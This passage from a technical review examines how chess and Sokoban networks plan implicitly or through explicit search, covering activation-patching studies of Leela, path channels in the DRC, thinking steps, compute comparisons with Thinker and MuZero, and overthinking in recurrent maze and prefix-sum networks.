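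It is also doubtful that the gain comes from anything like a search. Ye and colleagues changed the futures in the training data and measured how often the network then chose Stockfish's move:

| Futures in the training data | Accuracy of the next move |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| Random moves and random positions | 22.7% |
| Random moves, with the positions they lead to | 39.5% |
| Stockfish's moves, with the positions they lead to | 41.3% |

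Nearly all of the improvement remains when the future moves are random, as long as the positions result from those moves. The network seems to benefit mainly from learning how moves change the board, and only slightly from learning to tell good continuations from bad ones, which a tree search depends on.

Using more computation at test time, by running more rounds of filling in, improved DiffuSearch's accuracy only modestly, and much less than adding layers did. Predicting further ahead, up to seven moves, helped considerably, but in the main experiments each distance required a separately trained network. Predictions also became less reliable with distance. In a model trained on 10,000 games, the first predicted move was almost always legal, but the fourth was legal only about half the time.

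More training data can also make up for not predicting future positions. On the same 10,000 puzzles, DiffuSearch solved 58.5%. Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network, with 9 million parameters, solved 88.9% without predicting future positions, after training on more than 2,000 times as many examples.

### Look-ahead in a network of fixed depth

A network that plays well in a single pass may still look ahead inside its layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board. They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

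Their main test compares two almost identical boards, the original and one with a small change that spoils the solution. While the network processes the original, the researchers replace the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed board. If the correct move becomes much less likely, that square held information the network was using. One such square is where the player's *next* move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing its activations in a middle layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by a factor of about 6.5 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The effect was far smaller for even the most important unrelated square.

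Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that carries information from the square of this later move back to the square of the first. Setting a single number in that head to zero often did more damage than setting all the other 4,095 to zero. They also trained a simple classifier to read the later move from the network's activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

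These results concern one line of play, but a search has to compare several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disturbing the squares that belong to one line often made the network choose the other, so it represents more than one. Cruz also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves (the fifth and seventh in the sequence), though the seventh was barely detectable. The strength of the effects varied greatly with the type of position.

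The network runs each of its 15 layers once per position, so it cannot use more computation on a long combination than on an obvious recapture. It can also reach the right move at an earlier layer and then output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) showed this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by connecting the network's output stage to each layer in turn to see which move it would play if it stopped there. Its rating was 1082 after the eleventh layer, 1670 after the fourteenth and 2268 after the last. Yet in 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer produced the correct move and the final output was wrong.

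Most of these puzzles require a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead, even though its look-ahead still works normally. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play too strongly, so they shifted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

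An outside search can correct the error too. The network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the chosen one in 97% of the lost puzzles, so comparing those two positions would usually be enough. Leela's full program recovers the solutions when it searches long enough. It needs more search with the prior from the last layer than with the prior from the layer before, because the last layer gives the correct move too little probability. In puzzles the network already solves, the last layer's prior helps the search instead.

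## Sokoban: a recurrent network that plans without a model

Unlike Leela's chess network, the recurrent DRC of Guez and colleagues can run its layers repeatedly before it acts. At the puzzle game Sokoban, it rivals planners that use a learned model. Other researchers have since studied the trained network's internals, so we know in unusual detail how extra iterations change its plan and why they stop helping.

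### A puzzle with no way back

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. Other mistakes are harder to see. A box against a wall can only slide along it, and a box in a corridor can cut the player off from the rest of the level. The consequences of a mistake may not appear until dozens of moves later. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

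Guez and colleagues generated levels on a 10 × 10 grid with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets, and used their own networks to sort them by difficulty. Medium levels are those that a small network failed in ten out of ten attempts, and hard levels are those that a larger network also failed ten times. The DRC usually trains on 900,000 unsorted levels, most of them easier than these. It learns by trial and error, with rewards for finishing a level and for placing boxes on targets, and a small penalty for each move. Researchers call this model-free learning because the network is neither given the rules nor trained to predict the next board.

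### Nine layers per move

DRC(3,3) has about 1.3 million parameters. Two convolutional layers first encode the board. Then come three recurrent layers, each of which keeps two arrays, a memory c and an output h, with 32 numbers per square in each. An iteration updates them by

$$c \leftarrow f \odot c + i \odot j, \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c)$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Convolutions compute the arrays f, i, j and o from the encoded board, the output of the layer below and the layer's own previous output. The array f controls how much of the old memory remains, i ⊙ j is the new content, and o controls what the layer passes on. Each convolution covers 3 × 3 squares, so detailed information moves one square per layer. A shortcut also feeds averages and maxima over the whole board into the next iteration.

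The three layers run in order, and the top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer. After three iterations, or nine layer steps in sequence, a small output network turns the top layer's state into a probability for each move. The encoded board enters every layer at every iteration, so the design has recall.

The hidden state carries over from one move to the next, so the network can keep refining a plan while carrying it out. A solution of 30 moves takes 90 iterations. Training adjusts the weights over stretches of 20 moves, or 60 iterations, which prepares the network for long runs, though the board normally changes during them.

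Repeating layers saves parameters but does not in itself improve performance. Guez and colleagues found that one layer repeated nine times did worse than three layers repeated three times. A network with nine different layers, each run once, learned more slowly at first than the repeated three-layer network but ended with about the same performance. When both were trained on medium levels, the nine-layer network solved 94% of levels and the repeated three-layer network solved 91.5%.

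### What thinking steps add

Guez and colleagues tested whether the network could use more time by holding the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. Each of these steps ran three more iterations on the same board. Success on medium levels rose by about 5 percentage points. A recurrent network whose hidden state was not laid out as a grid did not improve, so recurrence alone does not explain the gain.

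Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the network again and found a gain of 4.7 points from six thinking steps. Beyond 16 steps, success fell slightly. A later paper by Taufeeque and colleagues gives the results by difficulty, along with those for DRC(1,1), which has one recurrent layer and runs it once per move:

| Network | Levels | Solved without thinking steps | Solved with six |
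|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | unsorted | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| DRC(3,3) | medium | 76.6% | 81.3% |
| DRC(3,3) | hard | 42.8% | 49.7% |
| DRC(1,1) | unsorted | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| DRC(1,1) | medium | 28.1% | 33.9% |
| DRC(1,1) | hard | 7.8% | 9.8% |

The larger network gains the most points on hard levels, but it also fails most often there. Six thinking steps remove about a fifth of its failures on medium levels and only an eighth on hard ones. Thinking steps also don't make up for a smaller network, since DRC(1,1) with them solves fewer than half as many medium levels as DRC(3,3) without them.

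The 4.7 points are also a net gain. With six thinking steps, the network solved another 6.9% of the levels but failed 2.2% that it had solved before.

Thinking steps seem to help mostly by preventing greedy pushes. On levels that the network solves only with thinking steps, it puts the first box on a target about four moves too early without them. In one example, it blocked one box's route while pushing another towards its target. After six thinking steps, it placed the boxes in an order that left room for all of them.

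Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the network with A*, a classical search that expands the position with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. If the network worked similarly, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A* expands more positions. They report no correlation in one part of the paper and a weak one in another, though levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions. The weak or absent correlation with A* makes it unlikely that the network runs A* with the same estimate, but it does not rule out other kinds of search, because a level where one estimate is misleading may be easy with another.

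### Walking in circles to gain time

The trained agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Training need not eliminate this habit, even though each move carries a penalty of 0.1 in the version of the game that Taufeeque and colleagues used, because finishing a level gives a reward of 10. Ignoring discounting, a wasted move makes up for its penalty if the three iterations the network runs during it raise the chance of finishing by one percentage point.

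Taufeeque and colleagues looked for evidence that circling serves to gain time rather than being a sign of confusion. They recorded 13,702 circles on medium levels and found that most began within the first five moves, when a wrong push is most dangerous. They also used probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a network's activations, to read the planned pushes from the hidden state. On hard levels, the plan at the start of a circle scored 51% for agreement with what the agent later did, compared with 68% at the same point in other levels. The plan then improved about 60% faster per move than it did outside circles.

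The experiments that changed how the agent could spend its time are more convincing. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the network with an extra action that does nothing and carries a smaller penalty than a move. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agent waited instead of circling, while the total time it spent waiting and circling stayed about the same. Even so, some circles are probably accidents.

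The 4.7 points therefore measure the gain from forced thinking beyond what the agent already gets from the time it takes on its own. The gain from forced thinking appeared within the first 70 million moves of training. On medium levels it later shrank slowly, perhaps because the network was learning when to pace.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained two kinds of probe on their own DRC(3,3). For each square, one predicts the direction in which a box will next leave it, and the other predicts the direction from which the agent will next enter it. Both can also predict "never". Each probe is given only the 32 memory values that one layer holds for that square, but it predicts far better than a probe given the board itself.

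The probes' predictions across the whole board form paths that join boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps, these paths matched its later behaviour more closely over the 15 extra iterations. During training, the agent began to benefit from thinking steps at about the same time as the probes began to detect its plans.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plan. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same destination, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and at the start of the long route they added the vector for the direction it takes. Making these changes in the top layer sent the agent along the long route in 98.8% of cases and made it push a box along the long route in 80.6%. Random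 vectors of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. In the bottom layer, the change to the box's route worked only 56% of the time.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on ordinary hard levels, where a change of plan can make the level unsolvable. They changed the direction of a push in 49% of cases. The network mostly resisted changes that would have trapped a box. When they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%.

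### Is it a search?

Both groups conclude that the network forms plans and acts on them, but they disagree about whether it searches. Bush and colleagues saw paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, which they interpret as a parallel form of bidirectional search. In some levels, the network first planned an obvious route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which box would go to which target. They take such revisions as evidence that the network evaluates its plans.

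Taufeeque and colleagues define search more narrowly, as generating several plans, predicting how good each one is and picking the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. Using probes, they could read the network's value estimate for the whole level from its hidden state, but they found no separate values for competing plans.

Neither group had strong evidence about whether the network evaluates its plans. Bush and colleagues inferred that it does from selected examples, but the plans in those examples might have changed for other reasons. Taufeeque and colleagues found no comparison between plans, but one might exist in a form their probes could not detect.

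### How a path grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the answer in the network's weights. The three layers have 96 channels in total, each a grid with one number per square. The researchers found that 59 of these are path channels, which store future moves. For example, a strong activation at a square in a channel for pushing right means that a box on that square will go right.

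Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous move lowered the network's success rate by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. The number of channels erased doesn't fully explain this difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the success rate by 41%.

A path starts next to a box or a target, where the weights that process the board activate the path channels. Other weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, then extend the path from either end, one square at a time. The kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so a path usually runs straight until something blocks it. Because these weights encode where a push will take a box, the network has learned part of a world model, even though it was never trained to predict the next board.

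Walls produce negative activations. When a path runs into a wall, the same kernels carry the negative activation back along the path and erase its last squares. In one 20 × 20 level, a path growing backwards from the target went straight at a junction, turned at a wall and reached a dead end. The negative activation then spread back and weakened the path until the other branch at the junction, which led to the box, took over. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activation at the dead end to be positive, the network instead planned a route through the wall.

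If two routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other. Suppose their activations are 0.50 and 0.45, and each iteration adds half the gap to the stronger one and subtracts the same amount from the weaker one. The gap then doubles each time, and after four iterations the activations are 0.875 and 0.075. In the real network, a slightly stronger route also wins within a couple of moves. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

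This competition could erase a push that the agent needs later, since two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. Separate long-term channels outside the competition store the later push until the earlier one is finished. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main features in four more networks trained from different random starting weights.

So the network can hold two routes at once and choose between them, as Bush and colleagues supposed, but it does not choose by predicted reward. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by writing two routes into the hidden state, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and picked the longer one, whose activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, the network picked the short one.

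Normally both routes start from nothing and grow at about the same speed, so the shorter one connects first and the network selects it. Similarly, breadth-first search finds shortest paths because it explores all paths one step at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret the activations as a rough value function, because the activations spread the effects of targets and obstacles along a path and decide between branches. Whether this counts as search depends on whether the comparison must include the penalty for each move, which these activations leave out.

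### Why more iterations cannot reach farther

Because the paths grow one square at a time, a larger board might need only more iterations. The original output network accepts only 10 × 10 boards, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that read the next move at every square, and combined the probes' outputs. On medium levels, the combined probes chose the same move as the original network 78% of the time.

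With it, the network solved 64 of 484 published levels larger than 10 squares in both directions, and 221 of 486 that fit the original size. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of its training levels. On most collections, two to four thinking steps helped a little and more did not. One level needed at least 32 steps, and another needed 128. The network solved one other level with up to 16 steps but failed it with 32 or more, an example of the overthinking better known from maze-solving networks.

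Taufeeque and colleagues then built zig-zag levels, in which the agent has to push boxes through a long winding corridor. The route is obvious to a person, and the levels can be made any size. The network solved them up to 15 × 15 but solved none that were 16 × 16 or larger, however many thinking steps it had. It pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the route.

Taufeeque and colleagues later found the cause, which is that the activation weakens as a path grows and fades out after 10 to 15 squares. A simple model shows why more iterations cannot repair this. Suppose the activation next to a box is 1, and each further square settles at r times the activation of the square before it. Then the k-th square settles at

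$$a_k = r^k$$

Once the signal has reached that square, it is at a fixed point, and further iterations don't change it. If r is 0.85 and an activation below 0.1 is too weak to guide the agent, the path ends after 14 squares, and only a larger r can extend it.

The values in value iteration also shrink with distance, by a factor of 0.9 per square in the puzzle at the start of this report. Value iteration still works on any board because it picks the larger of two values, even if both are tiny. In the DRC, a path probably has to outweigh other contributions that do not shrink with distance. The DRC's training levels have a playable area of only 8 × 8 squares, so training did little to reward sustaining longer paths.

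To strengthen the signal, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the hidden state, which include the extension kernels. They did not retrain anything. Their summary says that a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a 40 × 40 level. Their detailed account instead credits a factor of 1.2, which also solved zig-zags up to 25 × 25, and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4. The lower figure is therefore more likely to be right. In the simple model, the two factors have these effects:

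| Factor | r | Activation after 14 squares | After 40 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.0015 |
| 1.2 | 1.02 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.19 | 11 | about 1,050 |

The real network limits its activations, so they cannot grow to 1,050. But if every path is at full strength, a negative activation from a dead end may no longer be enough to erase one. This would explain what Taufeeque and colleagues saw at a factor of 1.4: the network could not backtrack, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. Even with a factor of 1.2, the signal fades on much larger levels.

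The strengthened network used the same probes to choose its moves, so the substitute output cannot have been the main obstacle. The network already had a procedure that could solve the larger level, but with its original weights that procedure settled on a path that was too short. Thinking steps can help the network reach its fixed point but cannot correct that fixed point if it is wrong.

### When a policy has too little computation

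A policy can also fail because, whatever its weights, it has too little time to compute the right answer. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* proves that this can happen for some problems. It treats a policy as a program that reads a state of n bits and chooses between two actions. The policy is t-bounded if it always finishes within t(n) steps.

The theorem compares two time limits, g and t, where g(n) grows more slowly than t(n)/log t(n), such as g(n) = n² and t(n) = n³. There is then a decision problem that some policy solves perfectly in time proportional to t(n), while every g-bounded policy earns an arbitrarily lower reward. The proof assumes that all the programs are shorter than some fixed length.

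The proof constructs a problem in which each state is the text of a program followed by padding. The right action in each state is the opposite of what its program would choose there. A slower policy with enough time can simulate the program and do the opposite. A g-bounded policy is itself a program, so one of the states contains its own text. If the padding is long enough for the slower policy to finish the simulation, the g-bounded policy must be wrong there. The penalty for a wrong action can be any size, so there is no limit to how much the g-bounded policy can lose.

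A second theorem extends this to longer tasks. The agent has to answer correctly many times in a row, and each correct answer removes one symbol of padding. There are finitely many training tasks, so a fast policy can store all their answers in a table and score perfectly in training. It still fails on infinitely many longer tasks, which a policy with more time can solve.

These theorems prove that more computation is sometimes necessary, but the problems are highly artificial. If programs may be up to 1,000 bits long, a state containing the policy's own text comes up about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts, so the penalty has to be enormous to matter. The theorems also concern the best possible policy within a time limit, which training may never find. The DRC failed on the zig-zag levels however many iterations it was given.

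The paper's experiments use more ordinary tasks and a small recurrent block with the update

$$c_{i+1} = f_i \odot c_i + (1 - f_i) \odot I_i$$

where both f and the new content I depend on the current hidden state and on the original input, so this design has recall too. The tasks include Boxpick, in which an agent carries boxes to targets, Lights Out, in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbours, and simulated robot control. For each task, the researchers trained separate networks that ran the block different numbers of times.

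More iterations usually helped, but on the puzzles performance often peaked at five. On the hardest Boxpick and robot manipulation tasks, going from one iteration to ten raised success rates up to tenfold, while navigation tasks gained little. With ten iterations, the network solved 72% of its training tasks in Lights Out on a 4 × 5 board. A network with separate layers solved 0.3%, although it had about five times as many parameters and used about twice as much computation. The advantage depends on the task, however, since both networks solved about 99% in one of the three four-box versions of Boxpick. It also depends on the block, since most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers repeated a plain residual block instead.

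A network that computes more might succeed only because it collects better experience during training. To test this, the researchers let an agent with one iteration play Boxpick and trained a second agent with five iterations on the same recorded games. The second agent did much better, so most of the benefit came from the extra computation.

They also measured how much reward an agent loses if it drops from five iterations to one for part of an episode. In Boxpick, the loss was largest in the first half of the episode, when a wrong decision is hard to undo, and fell towards zero as the last boxes reached their places. In Sokoban, the DRC also moves in circles mostly at the start.

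The peak at five iterations means that training with a longer loop often brought no further gain on those puzzles. It is not evidence of overthinking, because the researchers never ran a trained network for more iterations than it had used in training. Each network also used the same number of iterations in every state, so it could not take extra time over a difficult decision the way the DRC does when it paces.

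## Sokoban: the two kinds of planner on the same puzzles

Other groups have tested both kinds of planner on the Sokoban levels that Guez and colleagues published. The scores are easier to compare than chess ratings because every group reports the share of puzzles solved, and the puzzles are of the same kind. But the groups gave their planners very different amounts of training and computation, and the ranking depends on whether one compares the planners at equal training or at equal computation.

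### Networks built to plan

Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with three networks that have planning built into their architecture. I2A learns a world model, simulates one rollout for each possible first move (here 15 steps long), and passes the results to the network that chooses the move. ATreeC arranges its layers as a tree that branches on every action to a depth of two or three moves, and passes values back up the tree. The third is the value iteration network from the opening section. They also trained ordinary networks, including a ResNet (a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers).

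| Network | Parameters | Solved after 2 × 10⁷ steps | Solved after 10⁹ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 2.0 million | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 52.6 million | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 2.1 million | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 7.8 million | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC | 3.3 million | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | 0.06 million | 12% | 56% |

The three networks with built-in planning came last, behind even the plain convolutional network, probably partly because their structures fit Sokoban badly. ATreeC looks at most three moves ahead, which is too few to reveal many mistakes. A value iteration network stores values for each square, but the value of a Sokoban position depends on where all the boxes are. On a 32 × 32 grid with obstacles and no boxes, where values per square are enough, the value iteration network solved 80% of levels after a million steps and the DRC only 30%.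 After ten million steps, the DRC solved 99% and the value iteration network 97%.

The baselines were also at a disadvantage. The value iteration network had only 3% as many parameters as the DRC. I2A reached 90% in its original paper, where the world model was trained in advance and new levels were generated throughout training. Guez and colleagues trained the model alongside the agent on a fixed set of levels, which they say caused some overfitting. None of the three designs searches deeply with an accurate model, so the table is good evidence against them but weak evidence against explicit search in general.

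I2A's performance also dropped more than the DRC's on harder puzzles, despite its rollouts. On levels with seven boxes instead of the four used in training, the DRC's success rate fell by 3.5 percentage points, compared with a reported loss of 34% for I2A.

### 48 minutes or ten hours

Guez and colleagues tested a strong explicit search on the 3,332 hard levels. They ran Levin tree search with a small network, DRC(1,1), as the prior, which limits how many expansions the search needs. They compared it with a larger network, DRC(9,1), that played without search.

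| | DRC(9,1) alone | Levin tree search with DRC(1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Levels solved | 80% | 94% |
| Levels left unsolved | about 670 | about 200 |
| Total time | under 48 minutes | 10 hours |
| Average time per level | under 0.9 seconds | 10.8 seconds |

The search took at least 12.5 times as long and left 70% fewer levels unsolved. Each of the roughly 470 additional levels took more than a minute of extra computation. The search probably gained even more over its own prior, a smaller DRC, because smaller DRCs generally solve fewer levels than larger ones.

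The comparison does not control for many factors. Levin tree search uses the exact rules and can backtrack from a dead end in its tree, whereas one wrong push by the DRC loses the level. The two methods also used different networks, and a search with DRC(9,1) as its prior might have been faster or solved more levels. In ten hours, DRC(9,1) could have attempted every level a dozen times. The choice of levels also puts the DRC at a disadvantage, because Guez and colleagues had selected levels that a DRC failed to solve.

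The reported times are also only totals. A search usually solves easy levels quickly and spends most of its time on the rest, so it may have solved 80% of the levels well before the ten hours were up. Without a curve of levels solved against time, the factor of 12.5 only compares two particular runs and doesn't show how much longer search takes in general.

### Thinker: learning how to search

In Thinker, the system of Chung and colleagues, the agent takes 19 imaginary steps in its learned world model and then makes a real move as the twentieth. At each imaginary step, it chooses a move to imagine and whether to return to the real position afterwards, though it must return once it is five moves deep.

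At every step, the agent's network receives a short summary of the tree so far. This includes how often the agent has tried each move, the average and best returns it found, and the model's own policy prior and value estimate. Only real moves earn rewards, but ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the imaginary steps that led to them. To stop the imaginary steps from counting as delay, Chung and colleagues set the discount per step to

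$$\gamma^{1/20} = 0.97^{1/20} \approx 0.9985$$

so that a full cycle of 20 steps discounts the future by the usual 0.97.

After 50 million real moves, Thinker solved 94.5% of levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the model. When Chung and colleagues replaced the imagined moves with random ones, performance fell sharply, so much of the benefit comes from learning which moves to imagine.

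Thinker's learned search tends to follow one line of play until it reaches the depth limit or simulates a mistake it can't undo, whereas MCTS goes back to the root after every new node. With Thinker's own world model, MCTS needed 1,280 simulations to perform as well as Thinker did with 20 steps. That factor of 64 somewhat overstates Thinker's advantage, because the world model was trained on the positions Thinker visits, and each of Thinker's steps also runs the agent's network.

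Chung and colleagues then changed the number of steps at test time for an agent trained with 20. Even at the end of training, planning raised its success rate significantly above that of the prior acting alone. In most of MuZero's tasks, by contrast, the trained prior did nearly as well without search. Thinker can't use extra test-time computation as easily as MCTS can, because its input encodes the current step as one of 20 positions and training never includes a twenty-first. More steps might not help much anyway, since agents trained with ten steps did as well as those trained with 20.

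An explicit search also produces a plan that an observer can use to predict the agent's actions. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained networks to predict an agent's next five Sokoban moves. For MuZero, the share of cases with all five correct rose from 40% to 87% when the predictor also received the most visited line of the search. The DRC's hidden states helped only moderately. Running the DRC inside an accurate world model and observing its actions worked better, but when the model was poor, this method lost more accuracy than reading an explicit plan did.

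### Equal frames, equal time or equal operations

Chung and colleagues compared Thinker with other agents after the same number of frames, where one frame is one real move. DreamerV3, a recent version of Dreamer, does not search when it acts.

| Agent | Solved after 2 × 10⁷ frames | Solved after 5 × 10⁷ frames | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinker | 88% | 95% | 7 days |
| DRC, original results | 80% | 93% | not given |
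| DRC, reproduced | 68% | 92% | 2 days |
| DreamerV3 | 12% | 32% | 8 days |
| MuZero | 0% | 21% | 10 days |

At 5 × 10⁷ frames, Thinker is ahead of the DRC, and MuZero is far behind. But MuZero's 21% comes from early in the training runs of Hamrick and colleagues, whose agents eventually solved 97% of levels with 25 simulations per move. This comparison therefore measures how fast MuZero learns, and is weak evidence of how well its search works after full training.

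MuZero's result in the table also depended on its world model. In the later study, Chung, Niekum and Krueger gave MuZero and Thinker the same model design, which also learns to predict the image of the board, and trained both on 25 million moves. MuZero did better than in the original comparison, though Thinker still came first.

With equal training time, the DRC probably overtakes Thinker. It failed on about 7% of levels after 5 × 10⁷ frames and 1% after 10⁹. If its failure rate follows a power law between these points, then after n frames it is

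$$7\% \times \left( \frac{n}{5 \times 10^7} \right)^{-0.65}$$

In seven days, the DRC could train on 1.75 × 10⁸ frames and would fail on about 3% of puzzles, compared with 5.5% for Thinker. Chung and colleagues also describe a simpler Thinker without recurrent memory, which performed about as well and trained in three days. In three days, the DRC could train on 7.5 × 10⁷ frames and would fail on about 5% of puzzles, roughly the same as the simpler Thinker.

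Comparing methods at equal numbers of frames is fair when experience is hard to collect, as it is for a physical robot. In Sokoban, a simulator generates frames with very little computation, so time or the number of operations matters more. Time depends on the hardware and on how well each group wrote its code, so the number of operations is a better basis for comparing the methods themselves.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison possible with a newer recurrent network, which carries its hidden state forward like a DRC but runs its layers only once per move. Anokhin, who had also worked on Thinker, tested the network at three sizes. The table gives the best result at each size, all from four-layer networks, and rough multiplication counts based on the published layer sizes.

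| Agent, after 5 × 10⁷ steps | Test levels solved | Multiplications per move |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3), reproduced | 91.3% | 0.13 billion |
| Recurrent network, small | 92.7% | 0.15 billion |
| Recurrent network, medium | 96.7% | 0.5 billion |
| Recurrent network, large | 98.7% | 8 billion |
| Thinker | 94.5% | at least 3 billion |

Thinker's count is high because it processes each predicted image again before it imagines the next move. The count treats every imagined step as reaching a new position, and it leaves out several parts of the model. The medium recurrent network, which plans implicitly, solved more levels with at most about a sixth of the multiplications. It also trained faster, since even the largest recurrent networks took no more than about a day, mostly on one or two GPUs.

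The lead is not conclusive. Anokhin and colleagues took Thinker's score from the 2023 paper rather than retraining it, and they used a different implementation of the game. They also tried many network shapes, while Thinker had only one. A larger or more efficient Thinker might close the gap. All these scores are for unfiltered levels, and explicit search had its clearest advantage on the hard levels.

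Most of the recurrent network's strength comes from planning across moves. When Anokhin and colleagues trained large four-layer networks that carried no state between moves, the best solved only 78.5% of levels. With 16 layers, such networks reached 93.0%. They also used probes to read the planned route from two large networks that did carry state. The four-layer network had a more complete plan at the start of a level, but the two-layer network caught up within a few moves and solved almost as many levels. This is possible because the early moves of a Sokoban level often involve only walking, which gives the network time to plan before it pushes anything.

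A planner without memory has to finish its plan before each move. Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Actor*, trained a looped transformer to do this. It repeats one block up to 16 times and stops when another iteration barely changes the move probabilities. They compared it with two ordinary transformers. One had the same number of parameters but ran its block only once, and it learned almost nothing. The other matched the looped network's number of operations by using 16 separate blocks, which gave it 16 times as many parameters, but it solved only about half as many levels.

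The looped network also clearly outperformed a DRC(3,3), but Rusch and colleagues had removed the DRC's memory between moves to match their own design. This probably hurt the DRC's performance a lot. In one of Anokhin's small eight-layer networks, the same change lowered the success rate from 86.1% to 74.6%.

The looped network can stop before its limit of 16 iterations. Stopping early made it over 60% faster, and a version that always ran all 16 did no better. In levels it went on to solve, the network used about six iterations on average with one push remaining and more than ten with 19 remaining. In levels it failed, the number of iterations had no clear relation to the number of pushes remaining, so the stopping rule did not reliably give the hardest positions more computation.

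## Mazes and prefix sums: running a recurrent network longer than it was trained

The looped network of Rusch and colleagues ran for at most 16 iterations in Sokoban. To test networks far beyond their training depth, researchers use simpler problems, where size sets the difficulty and a program can check every answer. They train a network on small problems with few iterations, then give it larger problems and more iterations without changing its weights. If accuracy rises with the extra iterations, the network has learned a procedure it can keep repeating.

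One such problem is prefix sums. The input is a string of bits, and each output bit is 1 if the number of 1s up to that position is odd. For example, the input 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. In the maze task, the network receives a picture of a maze and has to mark the route from start to end. A 9 × 9 maze has 5 × 5 cells, because the picture also shows the walls between them. An answer counts as correct only if every bit or every square is right.

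### More iterations for larger problems

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) were the first to get good results from running a recurrent network for more iterations than it was trained with, in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* They trained convolutional networks that repeat a block of four layers. Networks trained on 32-bit strings with ten iterations solved 31% of 40-bit strings when run for ten iterations, and over 90% when run for more. Networks with separate weights in every layer never solved more than 53%, even with hundreds of layers.

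Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13 × 13 mazes. Running them for five more iterations raised this to over 70%. Networks trained on easy chess puzzles and tested on harder ones showed only a small gain from extra iterations.

Schwarzschild and colleagues took each answer from the iteration at which the network was most confident, so they did not need to know in advance when to stop. But the answers were not always stable. In one maze, the output was correct for two iterations before a few squares flipped.

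### Overthinking and two remedies

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that this overthinking becomes severe in longer runs. On 13 × 13 mazes, the older design's accuracy reached 86% after about 40 iterations and then fell sharply. The same design solved none of the prefix-sum problems on 512-bit strings.

One cause is that the older design receives the problem only once, at the start, so every iteration has to preserve the problem as well as work on it. Suppose the trace of a wall in the hidden state keeps 99% of its strength per iteration. After 30 iterations it has 74% of its original strength, but after 1,000 it has 0.004%, which is too weak for the network to locate the wall.

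Recall prevents this with an extra convolutional layer that merges the original input into the hidden state before each iteration, so the network can restore any input information it has lost.

The other remedy is a training objective called progressive loss. Bansal and colleagues set a maximum of 30 iterations and did the following for each batch of problems:

1. They chose a random number n from 0 to 29 and ran the network for n iterations, without using these iterations to adjust the weights.
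2. They continued from that half-finished state for another k iterations, with k chosen at random from 1 to 30 − n, and measured the error of the answer.
3. They ran the network again from the beginning for all 30 iterations and measured that error too.
4. They adjusted the weights to reduce a weighted sum of the two errors.

Because the network cannot detect how many iterations have already run, it cannot learn a special step for the fifth one, for example. It also learns to make progress from states that contain mistakes. Starting from half-finished states raised accuracy on 512-bit strings from 90.3%, with n always 0, to 97.1%, with n random.

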